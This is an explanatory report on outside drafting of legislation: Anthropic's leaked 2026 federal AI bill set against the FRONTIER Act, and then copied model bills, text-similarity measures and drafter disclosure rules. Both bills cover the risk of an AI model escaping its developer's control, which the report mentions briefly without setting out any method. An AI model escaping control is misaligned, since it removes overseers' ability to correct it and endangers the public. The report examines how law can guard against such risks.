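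The July bill also replaced the three-year bar on state laws with a narrower one that never expires. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could request the federal reports and sue companies that broke the reporting rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads the clause as overriding the frontier AI laws of all three states. An argument that laws already in force impose nothing "new" looks weak, because the bill stops states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them.

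### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had published its general ideas in a June 2026 policy framework, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. At the time, the company was preparing to go public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk. That same month, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic take its models Mythos and Fable 5 offline, so the company had recent experience of officials blocking a model without a settled procedure.

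Anthropic's staff turned the framework into a bill and last edited it on 29 September, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Three people who knew of the effort told Politico that the company had been quietly pitching the bill (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed on the day of publication that the draft was its own, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

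The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies' models. A company could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department would then have to persuade a federal court.

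| Clause | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Size of company | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; higher for evaluators | $500 million in revenue |
| Harm that justifies blocking | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
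| Evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department, which can revoke the licence | Registered with the department; no licence |
| Report of an imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Safety standards | The department writes and updates them | The department has no power to set them |
| Who blocks a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at the department's request |
| The court's part | Reviews a final order afterwards, with deference | Decides first, without deference |
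| Length of an order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | 45 days |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |
| State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No express ban | Banned |

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act agree on more than the later quarrel suggested. Both use the same level of harm as California's law. Anthropic's draft would cover more models because its computing threshold is lower, but its revenue test would exclude some heavily funded companies that the FRONTIER Act covers.

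### One dangerous model under each procedure

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model next week. Its evaluator finds that the model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus, and that users can easily remove its safeguards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary consults the under secretary but decides alone, and can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent, even without a technical assessment. The secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and can cover the model's release, its further training and the company's own use of it. The department could therefore stop the model on the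 day it receives the referral.

The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the department holds. Within 30 days of the request, the secretary must decide whether adequate evidence supports the order. If it does, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it if the facts still justify it. The company can ask a federal court in Washington to review the case only after the final order is issued, and the court may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. A company that ignores an order risks a penalty of $10 million a day.

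Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has the same 72 hours to report. The evaluator's finding does not settle the question, so the Commerce Department must then prepare its own detailed case and petition a federal court. The judge examines the evidence afresh, considers the harm an order would do to the company, its users and the public, and decides whether to block the model for up to 45 days. The company can release the model at any time before the judge blocks it.

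The procedures therefore make different mistakes more likely. The FRONTIER Act could keep a safe model off the market for 45 days on weak evidence. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could review whether the evidence had justified it, though the company could still challenge the system on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model in use while lawyers prepared their case. This is worse if people can download the model, because a later order cannot recall the copies.

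### Objections to Anthropic's draft

Critics of the draft included Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin said the text made him "viscerally angry".

Critics of Anthropic's draft first objected to its treatment of evaluators, who could certify themselves and would have no licence to lose or standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim reports. His reasoning is sound, since companies would choose and pay their own evaluators. They would do so under the FRONTIER Act too, but an evaluator that is too lenient would risk its licence. The Act also lets the department demand an extra assessment at any time.

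Calvin objected mainly to the draft's instructions to the court, which tell the judge to consider the harm an order would cause "to the frontier developer, to users, and to the public" but do not mention the harm of not issuing one. A judge who had just found an imminent threat to more than 50 lives would be unlikely to ignore that harm, but the instruction could matter when the evidence was uncertain, as it often would be with a new kind of model. The FRONTIER Act also has its evaluators weigh benefits against risks, but it does not require the secretary to do so before stopping an imminent catastrophe.

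Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Anthropic answers that the draft preserves liability under state common law, the rules that judges have developed. But liability mostly means paying damages after people have been hurt, and Calvin was worried about losing orders that could prevent the harm.

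The draft's rigidity is harder to defend. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, and states could not fill the gap with their own audit rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argued that a federal law that overrides state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. Anthropic expects AI to improve very quickly, so it had unusually good reason to give the department the power to set such standards.

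### The case for the draft

Anthropic's draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim, one of the draft's harsher critics, praises its rules on how AI companies protect their systems. He also praises its provisions for models that escape containment and for the risks of automated AI research.

The best argument for putting a judge in charge is the danger of political abuse. An administration that disliked a company could claim that its model was an imminent threat and shut down much of its business. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would wait weeks for a court to review the evidence, and customers might leave before then. Anthropic's recent dealings with the government make this fear understandable, although Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from a law that made its products hard to block.

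The FRONTIER Act makes the secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose, though they might still use them by citing a different reason. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's draft also bars other agencies from suspending a model, but the company says the draft leaves export controls and national security powers in place. If so, the draft might not have prevented the order that took Mythos and Fable 5 offline.

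Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, compared the proposed court procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that those dangers are ordinary in size, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, in a quick court challenge. He added that even in workplace emergencies, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. An equally fast order for AI models would address much of the concern about delay while leaving the decision to a judge.

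The draft also shows a change in Anthropic's position. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to sharply limit enforcement before any harm occurred. By 2026 it accepted that the government should sometimes stop a model before it causes harm, though only after persuading a court.

### Anthropic's explanation

Within days of the leak, Cimino published a response, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's June framework would look like as a bill, so the company drafted one and shared it with "a small number of congressional offices". The draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of the company's ideas were too new to put into legal terms. Mowshowitz accepted that a circulated bill usually falls short of what its drafters want, but thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would offer this one as a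 starting point so late in the year.

Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause, whose wording he called "not precise enough". The new version would make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. The first change would matter more, because it would let states set some of the standards that the draft does not let the Commerce Department set.

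He was less definite on the other points. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that the government never uses the power, but offered no new wording. He said the draft had taken its thresholds from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. That explains the figures but does less to justify using them here, because California's law uses them mainly to decide what companies must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene.

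On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a more apologetic account. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. He also described the document as short of a formal bill. His account agrees with Cimino's about who asked for the draft, but it fits poorly with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on the policies in it. Neither man named the offices, so outsiders cannot check what the offices requested.

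### What publication changed

Before the leak, only Anthropic and the offices it chose could comment on the wording. Everyone else had the June framework, which supported a government power to block dangerous models. Readers could support that power without learning that, under the bill, judges would owe no deference to the Commerce Department and evaluators would need no licence. Most objections in October were about details like these. After Politico published the full text, lawyers and advocates found the disputed clauses over a weekend, and Anthropic soon agreed to change one. Outsiders never had the same chance to examine Amazon's draft of Virginia's privacy law.

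Drafting in private was not unusual. The sponsors of SB 1047 also worked on its text before the public saw it, but they announced their role at the start, so anyone could compare their interests with each amended version. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft seven weeks before introducing a bill but did not say who had advised them.

No member of Congress was publicly named as an author of Anthropic's draft. If a member had introduced it without mentioning the company, people could have read the bill but might never have learned who wrote it. Congress does not label a bill's outside sponsor, as California does, and federal lobbying reports do not have to include the drafts that companies give to legislators. Anthropic can also share its revised wording as privately as it shared the first version.

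## How much law begins as an outside draft

Prominent bills attract lobbyists and reporters, so cases such as the frontier AI laws are a poor guide to how often outsiders write legislation. Counts of ordinary bills vary widely. Reporters who compared bills from across the country with known model bills found that about 1 per cent were close copies. In California, where official analyses sometimes name a bill's outside sponsor, about 39 per cent of bills in one session had one. The figures differ mainly because the reporters looked for copied wording, while the California count included outside involvement of any kind.

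### Matching bills to known models

In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, published a two-year investigation of copied bills. The newspapers compared nearly one million bills from Congress and all fifty states with a list of model bills. Over eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from a model bill, and more than 2,100 of them became law. More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry.

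According to the newspapers' account of their method, also published by the Center for Public Integrity, a dozen reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills by searching groups' websites and news stories and by interviewing lobbyists and legislators. Software then looked for bills that shared a subject keyword and a string of at least six words with a model. It first reduced words to their roots, so that "walked" would match "walking". Each pair received a score out of 100, based on the longest passage the two texts shared and how many strings of at least five and at least ten words they had in common.

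The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more. They estimated that legislators had probably copied models less completely in another 10,000 bills, which would raise the share to about 2 per cent. That figure still leaves out bills based on unpublished models and bills that used a model's idea in different words.

The Center for Public Integrity built a second tool to find model bills that nobody had listed. It searched for language that bills shared and found it in about 60,000 of them, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Copy, Paste, Legislate*. Bills can share phrases for innocent reasons, and the reporters traced the origins of only dozens of the bills, so the figure is not a count of outside drafts.

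The reporters also interviewed more than 50 legislators who had signed on to copied bills. Half knew the text came from a model. Twenty said they did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill, and five insisted the bill was their own work, although several passages were nearly identical to the model. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was surprised to learn that he had signed on to 72 copied bills. He was the lead author of only one. Pennsylvania legislators recruit co-authors with short memos that don't include the bill's text or the name of whoever wrote it.

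### A worked example of text reuse

Take an invented clause from a model bill: "A company must tell each user that the chatbot is not a human being." It has 14 words and therefore ten overlapping five-word sequences. Suppose a legislator introduces the same clause with "service" in place of "chatbot". Five sequences survive:

- a company must tell each
- company must tell each user
- must tell each user that
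- tell each user that the
- is not a human being

A simple overlap score is the share of the model's sequences that also appear in the bill. Here that is five out of ten, or 50 per cent. Changing one word halved the score because that word was in five of the ten sequences.

If the legislator instead writes, "Users shall receive notice that they are communicating with software and not with a person," the duty is nearly the same, but no five-word sequence matches, so the score is zero. Tommy Thompson, a former Wisconsin legislator and governor, recalled doing something similar with ideas he picked up at ALEC meetings. He would "disguise them a little bit" and call them his own.

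Researchers commonly use two methods to make the test less sensitive to small changes in wording. One is *alignment*, which biologists devised to compare genetic sequences. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) applied it to about 500,000 state bills. The method adds points for matching words, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the stretch of text with the highest total. If each match adds one point and each mismatch or gap subtracts one, the clause with one changed word scores 12 out of a possible 14.

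*Cosine similarity* compares how often each word occurs in two texts, regardless of word order. The researcher multiplies each word's count in one text by its count in the other, then adds up the products. The researcher divides that total by the product of the two texts' lengths, where a text's length is the square root of the sum of its squared word counts. For the clause with one changed word, this gives 15 ÷ (4 × 4), or 0.94. A score of 1 means that the texts use the same words in the same proportions.

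| Text compared with the model clause | Shared five-word sequences | Alignment score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 5 of 10 | 12 of 14 | 0.94 |
| Paraphrase | 0 of 10 | 1 of 14 | 0.24 |

Both methods work well on small edits, but neither catches paraphrases. They can also suggest copying where there was none. Any two chatbot bills will use many of the same words, which raises their cosine similarity even if neither drafter saw the other's text. Legislative drafting offices also use stock phrases. Linder and colleagues give an example of two bills from Alaska and North Carolina that share the title of a proposed compact, but also the routine phrases "is amended by adding" and "to read".

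### California's sponsored bills

The San Jose Mercury News counted the bills that outside groups sponsored in California's 2007–2008 session. California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature* reports the total as more than 1,800, about 39 per cent of all bills. Roughly half became law, compared with about 20 per cent of the bills that legislators wrote alone. KQED, citing the same analysis, puts the success rate of sponsored bills at 60 per cent.

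Even at the lower rate, sponsored bills would account for about six in ten of the session's new laws. The political scientist Mary Kroeger found similar results in her study of California, where almost 40 per cent of the bills introduced and over 60 per cent of those enacted had an outside sponsor.

KQED identified only 712 sponsored bills in the 2013–2014 session, and all but four legislators had carried at least one. The low count does not necessarily mean the practice had declined, because KQED's reporters searched 20,214 bill analyses for variations of "sponsored by", and naming a sponsor was voluntary. Everyone they interviewed thought the public record understated the practice. Roger Dickinson, who had carried seven sponsored bills in the Assembly, told them that legislators don't like to admit an outsider wrote their bill.

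However, some sponsors supply only the idea for a bill and don't draft it. The California figures therefore measure how often outside groups start or back legislation, and the share of bills they drafted could be considerably lower.

In KQED's count, 67 per cent of sponsored bills became law, compared with 43 per cent of all bills. The gap could have several causes besides the sponsor's influence. Groups choose which bills to back, and few will pay for a campaign they expect to lose. They also look for an author who can get the bill passed. Many sponsored bills are probably small technical fixes that nobody opposes.

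KQED's counting method may also have inflated the success rate for sponsored bills. Committee staff usually write an analysis when a bill is due for a hearing, so the count may have missed sponsored bills that died earlier. Suppose groups sponsor 100 bills, of which 75 reach a hearing and 50 become law. The true success rate is 50 per cent, but a reporter working from the analyses would calculate 67 per cent. By contrast, the figure for all bills includes placeholders that never became real proposals.

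A fairer test would compare sponsored and unsponsored bills that had the same author, covered similar subjects, and had all reached a hearing. Even then, it would be hard to separate the value of the sponsor's draft from the value of the sponsor's lobbying.

### Which legislators copy

Political scientists have mostly attributed copying to legislators' lack of time and staff. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, combined a 1995 survey of state legislators with leaked ALEC records that listed 231 state laws based on its models that year. His statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in a state where legislators spent the least time on policy work and about two where they spent the most.

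Ideology mattered too, with the most conservative state expected to enact eight ALEC bills and the most liberal three. Ideology and legislative resources also seemed to reinforce each other. Moving from the best-resourced legislature to the worst-resourced added eleven ALEC laws in the most conservative state but only three in the most liberal, an increase small enough to be due to chance. In ten states with records on individual members, Republicans and junior legislators without leadership posts were more likely to propose ALEC bills.

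Hertel-Fernandez concludes that a ready-made bill, with research and talking points attached, saves work for legislators who already agree with it. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one year's data from 49 states, which may differ in other ways he could not measure. He later told the 2019 investigators that ALEC also offers legislators lasting relationships, and that progressive groups had not invested enough in such relationships. This shortfall may help explain why Consumer Reports and EPIC had more trouble passing their privacy bills than writing them.

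In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) studied copying between states. They collected nearly 400 laws on 12 policies and measured each law's cosine similarity to the closest earlier one. Legislatures with longer sessions, more staff and better pay copied less. The predicted similarity score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was about 21 points lower in California than in New Hampshire, or 14 points lower with a different measure of legislative resources. Money for staff seemed the most likely reason, but that result did not hold up in a second statistical test.

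California copies relatively little from other states but gets many of its bills from outside groups. Both can be true because a group can write a new bill for California alone. A well-staffed legislature may be better at adapting outside drafts but no less willing to accept them.

Copying can spread drafting errors and may make laws less effective. Hansen and colleagues cite a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it referred to the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Jansa also compared the results of state laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation. He told Route Fifty (2022) that copying was associated with "about a 12% reduction in success", though copied laws still achieved most of the benefit. The cause is uncertain, since a state that cannot afford legislative staff may also spend less on carrying out its laws.

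AI legislation may be less prone to wholesale copying than these studies suggest. *Complexity, Resources and Text Borrowing in State Legislatures* (Hansen and Jansa, 2021) looked at 18 policies and found that legislatures rework complex ones more than simple ones. Poorly resourced legislatures changed complex policies about as much as well-resourced ones did.

### Counts of AI bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, examined 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions. Legislators had introduced them between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers compared each bill with three models:

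- one that the human resources company Workday reportedly wrote and promoted
- the Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law
- ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act.

They split the texts into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. They counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences from the model legislation each had a match of 80 per cent or better in the bill. The score allows for added and deleted words, so lightly edited sentences can still match.

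| Model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These 25 matches make up at most 1.4 per cent of the bills, close to the national figure for all subjects. The closest match was a 2024 federal bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, which followed the Lawyers' Committee's text almost sentence by sentence but left out the part on data security. The Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU endorsed the bill.

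Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition helped reduce the number of Workday-style bills in 2025. That is possible, but there are too few bills to tell. Journalists had also linked the Workday text to a Connecticut bill that fell below the researchers' threshold, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed the count.

Similarity between a model and a bill does not show which one was copied from the other. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, but the researchers found four similar bills from that year. Some of those bills probably came first, and the model's drafters may have borrowed from them or from a shared source. ALEC finalised its model in August 2024, and one of the four bills that resemble it came from Utah, which already had a testing programme much like the one ALEC proposed.

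The researchers probably missed some copying. They used only the latest version of each bill, so they would not have seen copied passages that legislators had already removed. They also cut the 245 longest bills down to the parts around AI-related keywords, keeping on average less than a quarter of each.

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper presented in April 2026, examined more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Copied definitions can still greatly affect what a law covers. In the 2026 chatbot bills, the definition of a covered service determined whether a law applied to ChatGPT or a companion chatbot built into Instagram.

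The frontier AI bills of 2026 fit this pattern of partial copying. Massachusetts' S. 2630 copies California's text, but most of the other states' bills add provisions of their own, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.

Text drafted outside government also reaches the public through state documents that no legislature votes on. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) compared the guidance that states give schools and found passages in West Virginia's and Utah's that match a template from TeachAI, an education initiative.

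### What the counts leave out

Legislators seldom introduce near-verbatim copies of published models, but outside groups in California are involved in a large share of legislation on all subjects. None of the counts gives a separate figure for technology laws that began as outside drafts. The 2019 investigators classified models by the aims of the groups behind them. Pham and colleagues tested only three models and did not report how many of the similar bills became law.

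The counts also stop before the busiest period. Legislators were considering more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Goodwin's *Congress, State Lawmakers Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that states had enacted more than 100 new AI laws by 1 July.

The existing methods can miss or misclassify several well-documented laws. A search for known model bills would easily find the uniform act on electronic contracts. It would miss Virginia's privacy law, because Amazon's draft was never published, and it could wrongly flag Montana's right-to-compute act as a copy of the ALEC model that came after it. A count of California's sponsored bills would include SB 53, which had three outside sponsors, but not the chatbot law SB 243, which had none, even if outside groups influenced its wording.

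## How the drafters of bills are held to account

Outside drafts are hard to count partly because few American legislatures disclose who wrote a bill. Oregon and the Kansas House of Representatives require bills to name any outside group that asked for them. Elsewhere, the public usually finds out only through a candid legislator, a reporter or a leak. Reformers have proposed labeling model bills, publishing lobbying letters and giving legislatures expert staff. Each proposal would solve only part of the problem, and legislators have let many of them die.

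### What the public can find out

Naming a bill's sponsor is voluntary in California, and publicity may have made legislators less willing to do it. In 2010 a newspaper reported that 39 per cent of one session's bills had sponsors. A legislator's chief of staff told KQED that the lesson people in the Capitol took from the report was to stop identifying so many. KQED found named sponsors for 15 per cent of bills in 2013–2014, and for only 49 of the 908 bills that had analyses by mid-April 2015. Differences in counting could explain some of the drop, but the drop is consistent with what the chief of staff said.

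Lobbying reports give little information about who drafted a bill. Each quarter, California lobbyists list the bills they worked on but not what they did, so a company that wrote a whole bill can file the same entry as one that sent a letter about it. At least seven other states make lobbyists report on specific bills, according to a Common Cause count in Newsday (2024). Model bills can fall outside even these rules. Reporters for the Center for Public Integrity pointed out that model bills don't appear on expense reports or campaign finance forms, and that a group can supply one without registering as a lobbyist.

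Federal lobbyists also file quarterly reports that list their clients, the issues and bills they worked on, and which house of Congress they contacted, but not which members. A draft that nobody has introduced has no bill number, so it may appear only under a general subject such as AI safety. Under federal law, a written answer to a legislator's request for specific information is not a lobbying contact, and a company might argue that this exemption covers a draft that a legislator's office requested. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress. Outsiders therefore had no reliable way to find Anthropic's draft federal bill before it leaked.

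State drafting records can reveal much more where the law makes them public. More than half of the states keep their drafting files confidential, a specialist at the National Conference of State Legislatures told the Center for Public Integrity. In Wisconsin, where the files are open, one showed in 2014 that business groups had helped draft a bill making it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers. The next year, a file on the state budget showed that Governor Scott Walker's aides had asked for changes to the state university's mission statement, which undercut his claim that the changes were a mistake. Such files can show who asked for a clause, but they don't record what people settled by telephone.

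Tax rules let advocacy groups conceal the sources of most of their money. A charity must report its large donors to the Internal Revenue Service, which keeps the names confidential, and most other advocacy groups have not had to report theirs since 2020. ALEC's *Essential Policy Solutions* (2026) invites tax-deductible gifts from businesses and lists donor privacy among the causes it recommends to legislators. Governing found that a Mississippi law protecting donors to nonprofit groups came from a model bill and was almost identical to a bill that Michigan's legislature had passed months earlier. Some of the law's supporters did not know it came from outside the state.

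There is a serious case for donor privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list, because members whose names became public had faced threats and lost jobs. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general their major donors' names, even in confidence. A state that required every drafting group to publish its donors would probably face a similar challenge. For now, whether the public learns who funds a group depends largely on the donor. The foundation that funded one of SB 1047's sponsors publishes its grants, while Meta's reported funding of the Digital Childhood Alliance became public through unnamed sources.

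### How the main drafters compare

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) is the most open of the main drafters. In most states the governor appoints its commissioners for a fixed term, according to its *FAQs*, and in a few they serve for as long as the appointing official wishes. Its money comes from the states, publishers who use its acts, and occasional grants from foundations and the federal government.

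| Drafter | Who appoints the drafters | Open meetings | Published drafts | Disclosed funders | Who can remove the drafters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULC | Each state, usually through its governor | Open to the public | Every committee draft | Mostly state governments | The appointing official, immediately or when the term ends |
| ALEC | Legislators and private members apply to join; legislators make up the board | Legislators of either party can join and attend | Approved texts | Donors may stay secret | Voters can remove the legislators from office; only ALEC can expel private members |
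| Advocacy groups | Their own boards and managers | No | Published model bills; others usually at introduction | Donors may stay secret | Their own boards and managers |
| Companies | Their managers | No | Usually only at introduction | The company pays, if anyone knows it was involved | Their managers |

The public has little power to remove any of these drafters. Few voters could name their state's uniform law commissioners. A legislator on ALEC's board answers to one district, but the model bills the board approves may become law in other states.

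ALEC lets its opponents observe its meetings. The Daily Signal recounts that Chris Taylor, a Democratic legislator from Wisconsin, joined ALEC and wrote critically about a conference that had cost her nearly $1,000. Common Cause has posted minutes of a 2010 meeting of ALEC's telecommunications task force, which suggest what an observer might see. Legislators and private members each approved a resolution on broadband regulation, and the members were then invited to a reception paid for by Expedia and the trade association NetChoice.

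### The theory of private legislatures

Open procedures did not stop the ULC from writing a software act that favoured software companies. *The Political Economy of Private Legislatures* (1995), by the law professors Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, offers a general explanation for such results. It treats the ULC and the American Law Institute as private legislatures whose output depends on their procedures as well as members' good intentions.

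In their model, the experts on a drafting committee know the subject well and usually want reform. The members who vote on the draft know much less and have little time to learn. The institute's annual meeting, for example, spent no more than a day and a half on any subject. The members also can't easily settle disputes by agreeing to support one another's bills, as ordinary legislators do.

The predictions concern the form of a law as well as its content. A *bright-line rule* states exactly what someone must do: a bank must refund a disputed payment within ten days. A *standard* leaves more to a judge: the bank must refund it within a reasonable time. Schwartz and Scott predicted that a private legislature would:

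- resist major reform in general
- adopt bright-line rules when a single interest group dominates, usually to that group's advantage
- adopt vague standards, or nothing, when strong groups oppose each other.

Schwartz and Scott tested their theory mainly on the Uniform Commercial Code. Its articles on cheques and secured loans, where banks and other lenders had the most influence, contain detailed rules. The attempt to revise Article 2, on sales, set consumer advocates against sellers and software companies and ended in deadlock. Scott notes in *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* that he and Schwartz had predicted that outcome more than six years earlier. They had also admitted that their evidence was mostly anecdote and impression and came only from business law.

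Other scholars doubted the assumptions. Frisch and Alces (1996), in *On the U.C.C. Revision Process*, compared the code with the Bankruptcy Code, which Congress wrote. Mooney, in *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, summarises their reply and largely agrees with it. Frisch and Alces found no evidence that committee members represented groups that wanted reform, and suggested that the members might simply want better law. They added that the wider membership did debate the drafts and receive position papers, and that ordinary legislators also know less than the lobbyists who advise them. Schwartz, in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, answered that no critic had produced a rival theory that predicted the results as well.

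In the most useful reply, *The Uneasy Case Against the Uniform Commercial Code*, Rasmussen (2002) accepted much of the criticism, including the charge that a drafting committee full of lenders' representatives had ignored people injured by companies that could not pay all their debts. But he argued that such drafters should be compared with real legislatures, which interest groups also lobby and which often write hasty laws with gaps and contradictions. A legislature that tries to keep to a uniform text also has less room to hand out favours.

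The ULC's technology acts support part of the theory. Businesses and consumer groups disagreed over the privacy act, and it relies on a six-factor test that leaves much to judgement, as the theory predicts. The revised act on online accounts has a clear consent rule that suits the technology companies, which looks like the work of a dominant group. But the companies gained their power over the text by helping to defeat the earlier version in state legislatures, so a theory that covers only the drafting body would leave out the main cause.

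Schwartz and Scott wanted to keep both bodies but return them to technical subjects where people already agree on the goals. The ULC already tries to avoid controversial subjects, which protects its reputation but leaves the most disputed technology laws to drafters whose work is harder to monitor.

### The case for and against outside drafting

States have strong practical reasons to use bills drafted outside government. The Uniform Law Commission says it gives states services that most could not otherwise afford or duplicate. Even in well-staffed California, term limits have reduced legislators' experience. A tested model can also save a state from expensive mistakes. One Idaho legislator told KREM that he liked model bills that had already survived in court. That is a good reason to copy an old law, but a new template may not have been tested in court. Maryland copied parts of California's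 children's design code while judges were still deciding whether those parts were constitutional.

People have a constitutional right to petition the government, and a draft bill is a precise way to ask for a law. Most critics accept this. Dawn Penich-Thacker, who campaigned against an ALEC school voucher programme in Arizona, told the Center for Public Integrity that legislators were free to introduce model bills but should say where they got them.

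Defenders add that a draft has no force until elected legislators vote for it. This check can work. Consumer groups in California won changes to the Uniform Commercial Code's articles on bank payments, according to *Modeling UCC Drafting*, and legislators amended SB 1047 ten times. But it depends on legislators reading the text and feeling free to change it. Many who signed on to copied bills did not know where the wording came from. Some have also had divided loyalties. According to KochDocs' *2013 ALEC Bylaws*, ALEC's 2007 rules made its state chairs, who are often legislators, responsible for working to get its model bills introduced. ALEC had dropped that duty by 2013.

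The vote is an even weaker check on *agenda control*, the power to decide which options legislators consider. Suppose most members prefer a strict privacy law to a mild one, and a mild one to none. If the only finished bill is mild, they will vote for it, and the result will look like support for the position of the company that drafted it. Virginia's legislators were in roughly this situation when they received Amazon's draft. The same process can also hide a drafter's interest and spread an error through several states before anyone notices.

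Outside drafting also favours people who already have access. A large company can discuss a clause with legislative staff before a hearing, while a small group may first see it when the bill appears. Joe Simitian, a former California state senator, told KQED that carrying a sponsored bill was not wrong in itself, but that the legislator had to ask whether it served a narrow interest or the public. A legislator who hears mainly from the sponsor will find that question hard to answer.

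### Naming the drafter

Oregon has had a drafter disclosure law since 1975. *ORS § 171.127* (Oregon Revised Statutes) requires a bill to bear the name of any outside person, agency or organisation that formally requested it by giving a legislator or committee a drafted text. The bill's chief author must sign a statement that the list is complete. The section sets no penalty, and it does not apply to a lobbyist who supplies only an idea or rewrites a clause after filing. KNKX's *Oregon House Debates Whether To Ban Anonymous Bills* (2017) reported that the rules still allowed some measures to carry no name at all.

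The Kansas House adopted a similar rule in 2021, though technical problems delayed it until January 2024. The rule matters in Kansas because committees, not individual legislators, introduce almost 85 per cent of bills. It covers anyone who "requested the bill for introduction", whether or not they drafted it. The Kansas House of Representatives' *House Resolution No. 6004* (2025) keeps the rule for 2025–2026. Newsday found a lobbyist for the electric company Evergy named on a bill about how the state sets electricity rates. The Council of State Governments knew of no other chamber that printed such names, but it seems to have overlooked Oregon's law.

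Adam Thomas, a Republican member, said the change meant legislators had to know what their bills did. David Adkins, the council's director, thought the names might let busy legislators decide how to vote without reading the text, but he worried that the public would come to see lawmaking as "transactional". The Kansas Senate has no such rule. A company can also avoid being named by having a trade association make the request, and the rule does not reveal who funds an advocacy group.

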